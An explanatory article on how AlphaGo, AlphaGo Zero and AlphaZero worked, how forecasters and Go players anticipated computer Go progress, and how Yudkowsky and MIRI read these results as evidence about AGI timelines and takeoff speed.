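# AlphaGo and AlphaZero as Evidence About When General AI Will Arrive

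## What were AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and how did they work?

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. Two successors followed in 2017. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from human games, and AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

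Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI took the results as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, would arrive sooner than they had thought. Others replied that Go programs had already been improving at roughly that rate, or that board games reveal little about intelligence in general. Much of the disagreement depends on technical details, such as how much human knowledge went into each program and how much had to change before the same method could play a different game.

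### Why Go resisted the methods that worked in chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board. There is no luck or hidden information, so in principle a computer could find the best move by following every continuation to the end of the game. A game of $d$ turns with $b$ legal moves per turn has about $b^d$ possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives $b$ as about 35 and $d$ as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That is roughly $10^{123}$ sequences for chess and $10^{360}$ for Go.

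No computer can search all of chess or Go, so size alone does not explain why computers beat the best human players at chess first, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. Chess programs stopped the search after some number of moves and scored the position they had reached. The score came from a formula that programmers and strong players wrote by hand, which gave weighted points for pieces, pawn structure, king safety and other features. The programs combined this with alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play once it is provably no better than one already examined.

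Go had no such formula. All the stones are alike, and a group's value can depend on stones on the far side of the board. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found heuristics (rules of thumb) that worked, and programs eventually had to learn the knowledge from data. Extra processing power had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, while chess programs could use it to look further ahead.

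Monte Carlo tree search got Go programs improving again in 2006. From a given position, the program plays the game out to the end thousands of times with quick, partly random moves and records who won. The average result replaces the missing formula for evaluating positions. As it runs these playouts (also known as rollouts), the program builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more and more of the playouts on the moves that have done well so far. Programs of this type reached strong amateur level.

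### Ranks and ratings

Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of stones, or free moves, the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades and then the dan grades, each about one stone apart. Professionals have a separate scale of nine dan grades that begins near the top of the amateur scale, and computer-go.info treats these grades as only a third of a stone apart. Crazy Stone and Zen, the best commercial programs before AlphaGo, had reached amateur 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server.

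Researchers who compare programs mostly use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

DeepMind gave AlphaGo an Elo rating of 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 when it ran across many machines. The 250-point gap gives the larger version an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-250/400})$, or about 81%, against the single-machine version. It won 77% of their actual games. The DeepMind papers print the Elo formula with $e$ in place of 10, but their own examples are correct only with 10. A gap of 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning, corresponds roughly to one amateur dan on the Go server KGS.

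### AlphaGo in 2016

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights that training tunes to fit examples. DeepMind used convolutional networks, which had recently done very well at recognizing photographs, and gave them the board as a 19-by-19 image.

DeepMind first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS. This *policy network* outputs a probability for every legal move. On positions outside its training data, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group. DeepMind also trained a much cruder predictor for use in playouts. It was right only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

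Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, so in the next stage a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This is *self-play*. After each batch of games, training shifted the weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $\rho$ stands for the weights, $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the move $a_t$ it made in position $s_t$, and $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if not. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the purely imitative network. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

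DeepMind then trained a *value network*, which takes a position and outputs a number estimating who will win. The first version learned from whole human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same final result, so the network memorized games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind solved this by having the improved policy network play some 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each, after which the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The value network was the kind of evaluation function that chess programs had and Go programs had lacked, and it was learned rather than written by hand.

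During a game, tree search puts these pieces together. For every move $a$ in a position $s$, the search tree stores the policy network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of times the search has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average result of those tries, $Q(s,a)$. Beginning from the current position, the search steps repeatedly to whichever move maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

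where the sum runs over all moves $b$ in the position and the constant $c$ sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks with every visit.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from this position. Move A has 80 of those visits, an average result of 0.30 and a prior probability of 0.5, which gives 0.30 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.36. Move B has 9 visits, an average of 0.10 and a probability of 0.3, which gives 0.10 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.40. The search tries B next, although A has the better average result. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its results stay poor, the search returns to A.

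Once this descent reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways, with the value network's estimate $v$ and with the result $z$ of one fast playout. It blends them as

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.5, then updates the averages for every move along the path. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

DeepMind also tested how much each part contributed by switching parts off. The complete single-machine program rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without playouts, the older technique of playing games out. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517. Playouts therefore still contributed a lot in 2016. Human games did too, since the policy network trained to imitate human moves worked better inside the search than the one improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues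 suggested that this was presumably because humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. Self-play contributed mainly through the value network. The networks also received some hand-designed inputs alongside the board position, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a "ladder", a long zigzag chase across the board, would succeed.

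That version played the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks, and its value network learned from games AlphaGo played using search. DeepMind repeated this process of playing and training several times, which partly resembled the method later used for AlphaGo Zero.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned without human games. It received only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the colour to move, instead of AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs. It evaluated positions with its network alone, without playouts. One network with two outputs replaced the separate policy and value networks: $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$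 is the list of move probabilities, $v$ the predicted result and $\theta$ the weights.

The training loop runs like this:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, with essentially the selection rule given above, and turns the visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It draws its move from that list, with some extra noise so that unlikely moves get a chance.
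3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, $z$. The program stores every position from the game together with its $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$.
4. Training adjusts the weights on a random sample of positions from the last 500,000 games.
5. Every 1,000 training steps the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over as the source of self-play games.

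Step 4 minimizes this loss function, a measure of error that training pushes down:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those that came out of the search. The third penalizes large weights, which discourages memorization. (This $c$ has nothing to do with the one in the search rule.)

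The loop works because looking ahead with a mediocre network produces better moves than its first guess. Training then pushes the first guess towards what the search found in 1,600 simulations, so the next round of search starts from better guesses. Even at the end of the longest run, the network was still much stronger with search, rated 5,185 compared with 3,055 without it.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in two separate runs, and people often mix up their results. The shorter run took three days and 4.9 million games. Its program overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and beat it 100–0 at the end of the run. The longer run used a bigger network and took 40 days and 29 million games. Its program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version from early 2017 that used the new algorithm but still relied on human games and hand-designed inputs. The two programs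 were rated 5,185 and 4,858, and the Elo formula predicts that the stronger one would win 87% of games.

DeepMind redesigned the network at the same time as it dropped human data, so it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from dropping the data. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of games, switching to a residual network, a newer architecture from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 1,446 points higher than that of the version that played Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also started with some knowledge of the game. It had the rules, which it needed to simulate moves and score finished games, and its network was shaped to fit a square grid. It also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected.

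### AlphaZero

That last piece of knowledge holds for Go but not for chess, where pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which does without it and a few other things that tied the method to Go. Because many chess games end in draws, AlphaZero predicts the expected result, with a draw counting as zero, whereas AlphaGo Zero predicted the probability of a win. DeepMind also dropped the 400-game test in step 5, so a single network is updated continually and generates all new games. AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, with almost no tuning. The main exception was the exploration noise, which depends on how many legal moves a game typically offers.

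AlphaZero used the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and the network that plays chess cannot play Go. The researchers also had to encode each game's rules by hand, including castling rights in chess and captured pieces in shogi, as well as a list of possible moves, with 362 entries for Go, 4,672 for chess and 11,259 for shogi.

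DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs in chess and shogi that used alpha-beta search and hand-built evaluation, and against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero beat each of them over 100 games. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. The Go result is less impressive than it may seem, because AlphaZero did not play the much stronger 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

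The blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) collected the main complaints about the chess match: Stockfish had to spend one minute on every move, however obvious, played without its usual library of openings, and had too little memory for the hardware it ran on. The post also noted that the 64–36 score, counting draws as half, is a margin of only about 100 Elo points. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a 1,000-game match with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won clearly against a Stockfish with a strong opening library. These results answer the objections about time and openings. In the same set of tests, AlphaZero scored 91.2% against Elmo and 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, close to the earlier results.

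### The results in order

The scores below come from the DeepMind papers, except for the score against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. That score comes from a list of AlphaGo's matches in lecture slides from the University of Alberta (2017).

| Date | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 (published January 2016) | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion, professional 2 dan | 5–0 |
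| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Top professionals, online | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 |
| October 2017 (published) | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 100–0 |
| October 2017 (published) | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| December 2017 (published) | AlphaZero | Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
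| December 2017 (published) | AlphaZero | Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| December 2017 (published) | AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60–40 |

The first row leaves out five faster, informal games that Fan Hui and AlphaGo played that same week. Fan Hui won two of them, so a professional could still win some games against the October 2015 program.

AlphaGo's last matches against humans were in May 2017. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) announced its retirement from competition after the match with Ke Jie. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero is far stronger than any person is therefore indirect. It decisively beat versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. Nobody seriously doubts the conclusion, but the exact ratings are less reliable. DeepMind included the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol games in its calculations because ratings based only on games between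 AlphaGo versions came out unrealistically high.

### Timelines, takeoff speed and the people in the debate

The argument about what these programs meant for AGI mixed two questions. A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, usually a spread of probabilities over years. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Either can be short while the other is long. For example, someone might expect AGI in fifty years but think it would far surpass humans within a week. Evidence can also change one estimate without changing the other. A program that quickly surpasses human players is some reason to think an ability can grow fast once it starts growing, but not evidence of when that growth will start.

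Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has long argued for a very fast takeoff, in which one AI system improves itself and outgrows the rest of the world. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against him in a long public debate, and both called the scenario "foom". Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, also expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky. The research group AI Impacts gathers historical data on technology, including the record of computer Go, to inform forecasts about AI.

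In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side against Hanson, partly because Go programs had gone in two years from never threatening a professional to being far beyond human reach. That is an argument about how fast capabilities grow, not when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky gave no year for AGI in the post, and he wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

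## Did forecasters expect a computer to beat the best Go players so soon?

Some experts had expected to wait another decade for a computer to beat the best Go players, others expected a much shorter wait, and very few people had made a careful forecast. People who drew large conclusions from AlphaGo often started from the claim that experts had expected the ten-year wait. Later arguments also tended to merge two separate surprises. The larger came in January 2016, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, and the smaller came in March, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

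### Forecasts made before 2016

Two well-known forecasts from 2014 put a computer victory over the best Go players about ten years away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gave one in an interview with the magazine *Wired*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the other in *Superintelligence*, his book about the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur dan a year and, if that continued, might beat the world champion "in about a decade". Go players had felt much the same, according to Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the Fan Hui match. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, interviews from the day of the announcement, he recalled a feeling that computers would need "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level, a lower bar than beating the best player alive.

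Bostrom's estimate of a decade looks long even at the rate of improvement he cited, one stone a year. In July 2014, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and two colleagues reported in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap. At Bostrom's rate, a four-stone gap would close in about four years, around 2018. This estimate is rough because one handicap game is weak evidence of the size of the gap, and the world champion may have been stronger than that professional. Schaeffer and his colleagues also wrote that progress had slowed in recent years. They expected programs to match the best humans eventually but gave no date. Schaeffer, who ten years earlier had not expected this in his lifetime, thought it might plausibly happen soon.

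Some forecasts were shorter. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a world-champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years. He was right about the date, but he wanted to repeat Deep Blue's brute-force approach with chips that could search more than 100 trillion positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. He complained that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force. AlphaGo instead used learned judgement to choose the few moves it would examine more closely.

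In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and estimated that computers would overtake humans in about four years, which was only a year too early. But the programs then improved more slowly for a while, so anyone who had extrapolated the trend again at the start of 2015 would probably have got a later date. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

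Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, got Bowling's answer by asking him at a conference. Brundage published it shortly before the Lee Sedol match, in arguing that AlphaGo was less of a shock than the press coverage suggested. He knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected of computer Go, and he thought the people who said the victory came a decade early had cherry-picked the pessimists. Well before the announcement, he and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. Brundage also cited Alex Champandard, a game-AI specialist, who recalled that experts at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that Go programs could improve faster if Google or a similar organization made a concerted effort.

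Brundage was right that a few quotations cannot establish what a field believed, but that applies to his own examples too. Bowling gave his estimate in conversation, and Brundage reported it after AlphaGo had beaten a professional. Nobody counted how many experts would have agreed with Bowling and how many with Coulom. Brundage also granted that the result surprised some people who knew the subject well, including Coulom, and he thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

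### The surprise in January

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional Go player, in a private match on 5–9 October 2015, and Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. On 22 December, while the result was still secret, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities for future events, opened Adrian's question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015).

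Forecasters put the chance at 30% before the announcement and 90% after it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). Some doubt remained because users disagreed over whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. The question resolved as "yes" in March.

The jump from 30% to 90% shows that the news surprised people, but 30% was never a forecast of a long wait. The question covered a single year. If the chance had stayed at 30% every year, the chance of a win within two years would have been

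$$1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$$

The Metaculus crowd was closer to Bowling than to Coulom. The Metaculus question would have counted a win over any ranked professional, while Bowling and Coulom were talking about the very best players. The crowd also had newer information, since by late 2015 Google and Facebook were publicly known to be working on Go.

Some Go players had noticed DeepMind's work earlier still. Uberdude (2016), a strong British amateur who posted on the forum Life in 19x19, recalled that members had discussed an earlier DeepMind paper around the end of 2014. The paper described a network that predicted human moves with about 55% accuracy, and members had doubted that this accuracy was good evidence of playing strength. In February 2015, posters in the forum thread *Go and AI* (2015) discussed an announcement that Go would be a solved problem for AI by about 2016. One member could not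 work out what the claim meant, and guessed that it need not mean a machine would beat all humans. Outsiders therefore had public hints, but no sign of how strong the program had become once DeepMind added a value network and much more hardware.

### The surprise in March

Opinion was divided once the Fan Hui games were public. An AI expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) now thought superhuman play was "quite likely" to be within reach. In interviews published by Scientific American, Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave AlphaGo and Lee Sedol each a 50% chance. Schaeffer would have bet on Lee Sedol. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience, and noted that chess computers had taken eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. Still, he thought AlphaGo might reach the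 top within a year or two.

Go players were more confident in Lee. In the Life in 19x19 poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 80 of 113 votes went to Lee, 23 to AlphaGo, and 10 to "too close to call", though a few people seem to have voted after the result. Uberdude had expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1 but was very uncertain, because nobody outside DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October.

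Users of forecasting sites did better, regarding AlphaGo as a moderate favourite before the match. On 8 March, the day before the first game, they put its chance of winning at 64% on Metaculus and 65% on Good Judgment Open, a similar site run by a company that grew out of research on forecasting. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) now shows a final forecast of 98% from 571 forecasters, but the question stayed open until 12 March, by which time AlphaGo was leading 2–0.

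After the second game, some forecasters may have become too confident in AlphaGo. The Metaculus forecast for *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* was 25%. If the three games were independent and equally hard, that implies a chance of about 9% in each, since $0.91^3$ is about 0.75. Lee won the fourth game, but 25% events are not rare, so his win is at most weak evidence that forecasters overreacted.

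### Did superforecasters give AlphaGo only 20%?

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether AI progress would be gradual. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a case in which superforecasters, people whom Good Judgment has singled out for their unusually accurate records, had failed. He recalled that they had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and said that he had bet along with them and changed his mind afterwards.

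A reader checked this claim against the two sites, found figures of 65% and 64%, and called it false. The reader added that if much of Yudkowsky's argument relied on AlphaGo being a surprise, it mattered that he had misremembered part of the evidence. The reader also wrote that if superforecasters had been right about AlphaGo and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust superforecasting slightly more and Yudkowsky slightly less.

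Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular, and that neither site was limited to them. He linked to one superforecaster on Good Judgment Open, but acknowledged that his memory of reading the comment might be false.

The comment he linked to supports him on the narrower point. The commenter, whom another user addressed as a superforecaster, gave AlphaGo a 10% chance on Good Judgment Open, then lowered it to 5%, and called this one of his five most confident forecasts out of about 50. He argued that Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee without a handicap, yet had won two informal games against AlphaGo. Five months seemed to him too short to close that gap, since chess computers had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov. He also relied on commentary by the professional Myungwan Kim,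 who believed that AlphaGo would stop improving if it kept playing mostly against itself. A second superforecaster on the site gave AlphaGo an 8% chance, though he said part of that number was "playing the game", meaning that he was taking the site's scoring into account.

Two people are too few to show what superforecasters thought as a group, and nobody in the 2021 exchange gave an average for them. The user who questioned both forecasters said that others were at 60% or more. On Metaculus, a fairly large share of users had chosen 20%, but more than 80% of users had gone higher. There is good evidence that some superforecasters were badly wrong about the match, but it is unknown whether most of them were.

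The exchange on Good Judgment Open also shows where the pessimists' reasoning failed. The questioner pointed out that DeepMind had chosen to play in March when it could have waited, and had put up a million-dollar prize. A company that thought its chance was 5% would hardly do that. The superforecaster replied that he did not want to give DeepMind's actions too much weight. But he was judging AlphaGo by its games from October, and DeepMind knew how strong the program had become since.

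One commenter in 2021 argued that Yudkowsky's mistake, if it was one, made little difference, because forecasters had still been surprised, by the Fan Hui result in January rather than the Lee match in March. Metaculus forecasts did change a lot in January, but they concerned whether a program would beat any professional within one particular year. They cannot show that forecasters expected the best players to remain unbeaten for a decade.

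### What a surprise can tell us

Forecasters who were wrong about Go may have been wrong about AI, for example because neural networks could learn Go players' intuition much more easily than they expected. They may also have been wrong for reasons that have little to do with AI in general, such as not knowing how much effort someone was putting into computer Go.

Bostrom forecast a ten-year wait if Go programs kept improving at the existing rate. That rate came from small groups, such as Facebook's Go project, which had one or two people. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, including some of the leading specialists in computer Go, and used far more hardware than any earlier Go program. Progress sped up, so AlphaGo did not refute Bostrom's forecast, but anyone who ignored the condition and expected a ten-year wait was wrong.

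Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose you think it equally likely that Go intuition is easy or hard for neural networks to learn. You believe only small teams are working on it, so you give a win by March 2016 a 10% chance if it is easy and 1% if it is hard. When the win comes, your probability for "easy" should rise from 50% to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} \approx 91\%$$

Now suppose you had known that a rich company had put a large expert team on the problem. You might have given a win a 60% chance if the problem was easy and a 20% chance if it was hard. The same victory would then raise your probability that the problem was easy to only $0.60/(0.60+0.20)$, or 75%. Someone who learns about the team after the match should also end up near 75%, however surprised they were by the result.

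The large effort behind AlphaGo does not fully explain the surprise, since large efforts on hard problems often fail. Brundage wanted people to be less impressed, but he still thought it important that expert effort and hardware had succeeded on a problem with Go's reputation for difficulty. Estimates of how much of AlphaGo's lead came from new ideas rather than spending depend on the measured strength of earlier programs.

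Brundage thought gut feelings about the future of Go deserved little weight. He later scored about a dozen of his own AI predictions in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). His Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability he gave and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% to everything. He did best where he could extend a measured trend, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a field was hot. By the same measure, a 65% forecast that AlphaGo would beat Lee scores 0.12, a 20% forecast scores 0.64 and a 5% forecast scores 0.90. One match is too little evidence to rank forecasters, but most of the people whom the result surprised in 2016 had only been guessing.

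## Why did Yudkowsky and MIRI take AlphaGo as a sign of shorter timelines?

Yudkowsky and MIRI thought AlphaGo showed that existing AI methods needed fewer new ideas to reach human-level ability than they had believed. It mattered most to them that DeepMind had applied fairly general learning methods to Go, while Deep Blue's programmers had written its knowledge of chess in by hand. Neither said that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky gave no date, and MIRI said only that its staff had moderately raised their probability of AGI before 2035.

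### Yudkowsky's post of January 2016

Yudkowsky reacted on Facebook on 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui and six weeks before the Lee Sedol match. He wrote that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time might remain before AGI, and that non-specialists get alarmed too easily. He considered AlphaGo such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess or robotic cars.

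Yudkowsky quoted the summary of DeepMind's paper, which reported two results. AlphaGo's networks played about as well without looking ahead as the best older programs, which simulated thousands of games. The full program, which did look ahead, won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. The first result matters most for his argument, because a network that can pick good moves without looking ahead has something like a Go master's intuition.

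Yudkowsky said he had earlier, in private conversation, named "sharply above-trend performance at Go from a neural algorithm" as a warning sign. Neither a program that performed on trend nor a faster version of Deep Blue's search would have met that description.

Naming a sign in advance guards against hindsight, since it is easy to decide after an impressive result that this was the sort of thing to worry about. But Yudkowsky named his in private, so nobody else can check the wording or how many other signs he named. If he named twenty, it would mean little that one came true. When he wrote in 2017 that people had treated Go as such a sign, a reader on LessWrong, the forum he founded, asked who had said so. Another reader replied that Go had been on their own list, and that AlphaGo's success had made them far more worried, though much less so than many people they had talked to.

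Yudkowsky's support for the "above-trend" part was weak. He wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, "as the authors observe", but Silver and colleagues had written that people previously thought the feat was at least a decade away. Their statement was about expectations, which varied a lot and could differ considerably from the measured trend.

### Why AlphaGo counted and Deep Blue did not

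Yudkowsky explained the contrast with Deep Blue more fully in an October 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". When a computer does something impressive, AI may have advanced further than people thought, or the task may have been easier than they thought. Yudkowsky argued that a selection effect favours the second explanation, because the first impressive things AI manages will be those whose difficulty people had overestimated most. Some people once believed that a program would need real progress towards AGI to become world chess champion. Deep Blue did it with techniques that do not carry over easily to other problems, so people learned mostly about chess.

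The same selection effect applies to Go, which AI also mastered sooner than many people expected. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo looked like a product of relatively general insights that DeepMind had applied to one game. He did not think its method would scale up to AGI, and in the January post he denied that deep learning would be the final algorithm. But he did draw a conclusion about how hard the whole problem is, writing that "Human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and that current algorithms were starting to touch on its foundations.

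He left some of the steps implicit, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have no special faculty for Go. They learn it with the general learning ability of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which they also use to learn a great many other things.
2. Strong players depend heavily on intuition about positions, and chess-style search could not replace it.
3. AlphaGo acquired a working substitute for that intuition when DeepMind trained neural networks on examples with a great deal of computing power.
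4. At least part of what the cortex does is therefore easier to reproduce than it had seemed.
5. Fewer discoveries probably remain before AGI, so it may come sooner.

Yudkowsky added an earlier result that he considered a real sign, in which a single network design learned to play many old video games. This was DeepMind's work from 2014. Silver and Hassabis mentioned it when they announced AlphaGo, saying the algorithms had learned dozens of Atari games from the raw pixels on the screen. The Atari result strengthens the argument because AlphaGo, as one program that plays one game, cannot show that its method is general.

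In September 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still amazed that AlphaGo could exist. He compared it to a trillion spiders, each as clever as an earthworm, building nuclear weapons out of tissue paper. If methods as crude as AlphaGo's could master Go, better methods might achieve much more.

The step from 3 to 4 is the most doubtful. AlphaGo matched the results of human intuition, but it may have done so differently, with help from millions of human moves, some hand-designed inputs and a tree search. Step 5 also has a gap, because other things the cortex does may be hard even if Go intuition is easy, and a Go program gives little information about them.

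Yudkowsky also wrote that AlphaGo was evidence against the view that AI progress always follows a smooth trend, even before AI systems start to improve themselves. This conclusion bears on takeoff speed, and he said it had already been obvious to him.

### MIRI's statement of April 2017

MIRI made a more cautious version of the argument fifteen months later. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), dated 30 April, announced that senior staff had reassessed how far off AGI was and now considered shorter timelines more likely than before. It gave four lines of recent evidence and called the list far from exhaustive:

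1. AI research was visibly more exciting and better funded, which suggested that more top talent would move into it.
2. AGI was attracting more attention from scholars, and it was the stated goal of leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory.
3. Research groups associated with AGI were showing much clearer outward signs of profitability.
4. Successes like AlphaGo indicated that outperforming top humans in domains like Go was easier than people might have expected, and needed no new conceptual breakthroughs.

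Only the AlphaGo item is about what AI could do. The others are about people and money, and they affect timelines because more researchers with more funding should find the missing ideas faster. AlphaGo instead lowered the MIRI staff's estimate of how many significant breakthroughs AI needed to rival humans in other domains. The items overlap somewhat, because AlphaGo's fame probably brought some of the excitement and funding.

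In a footnote, MIRI argued that AlphaGo mattered because it showed that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles" when researchers scale them up to a task as difficult for humans, and as dependent on pattern recognition, as professional Go. MIRI did not consider AlphaGo a large conceptual advance, and sceptics often made the same observation about its design. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about advanced AI, told the Future of Life Institute that, at a high level, there was nothing "really radically new" in it.

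People who agree with Russell about AlphaGo's design can still disagree about timelines. If AlphaGo had needed a brilliant new idea, other hard tasks might each need one too, and no one can predict when such ideas will come. Since existing ideas and more computing power were enough for Go, MIRI thought they might also be enough for other hard tasks. A sceptic can answer that AGI does need new ideas, and that a program built without any is no evidence that they are coming. The two sides disagree about whether the remaining tasks resemble Go, and we can't determine that from AlphaGo's design.

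According to the footnote, programs had also gone from being unable to beat the worst professionals to dominating the very best "in the space of a few months". That slightly understates the time it took. The 60-game winning streak, which MIRI reported in its newsletter in early 2017, was domination, but it came about fifteen months after the Fan Hui match.

MIRI's researchers had no consensus on timelines. As a group, they still gave "medium-to-high probability" to AGI not being developed by, for example, 2035. But on average they now gave "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. This is compatible with surveys a LessWrong commenter had cited in 2016, in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. MIRI gave no percentages, so nobody can work out how far its estimate had moved or how much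 of the change came from AlphaGo.

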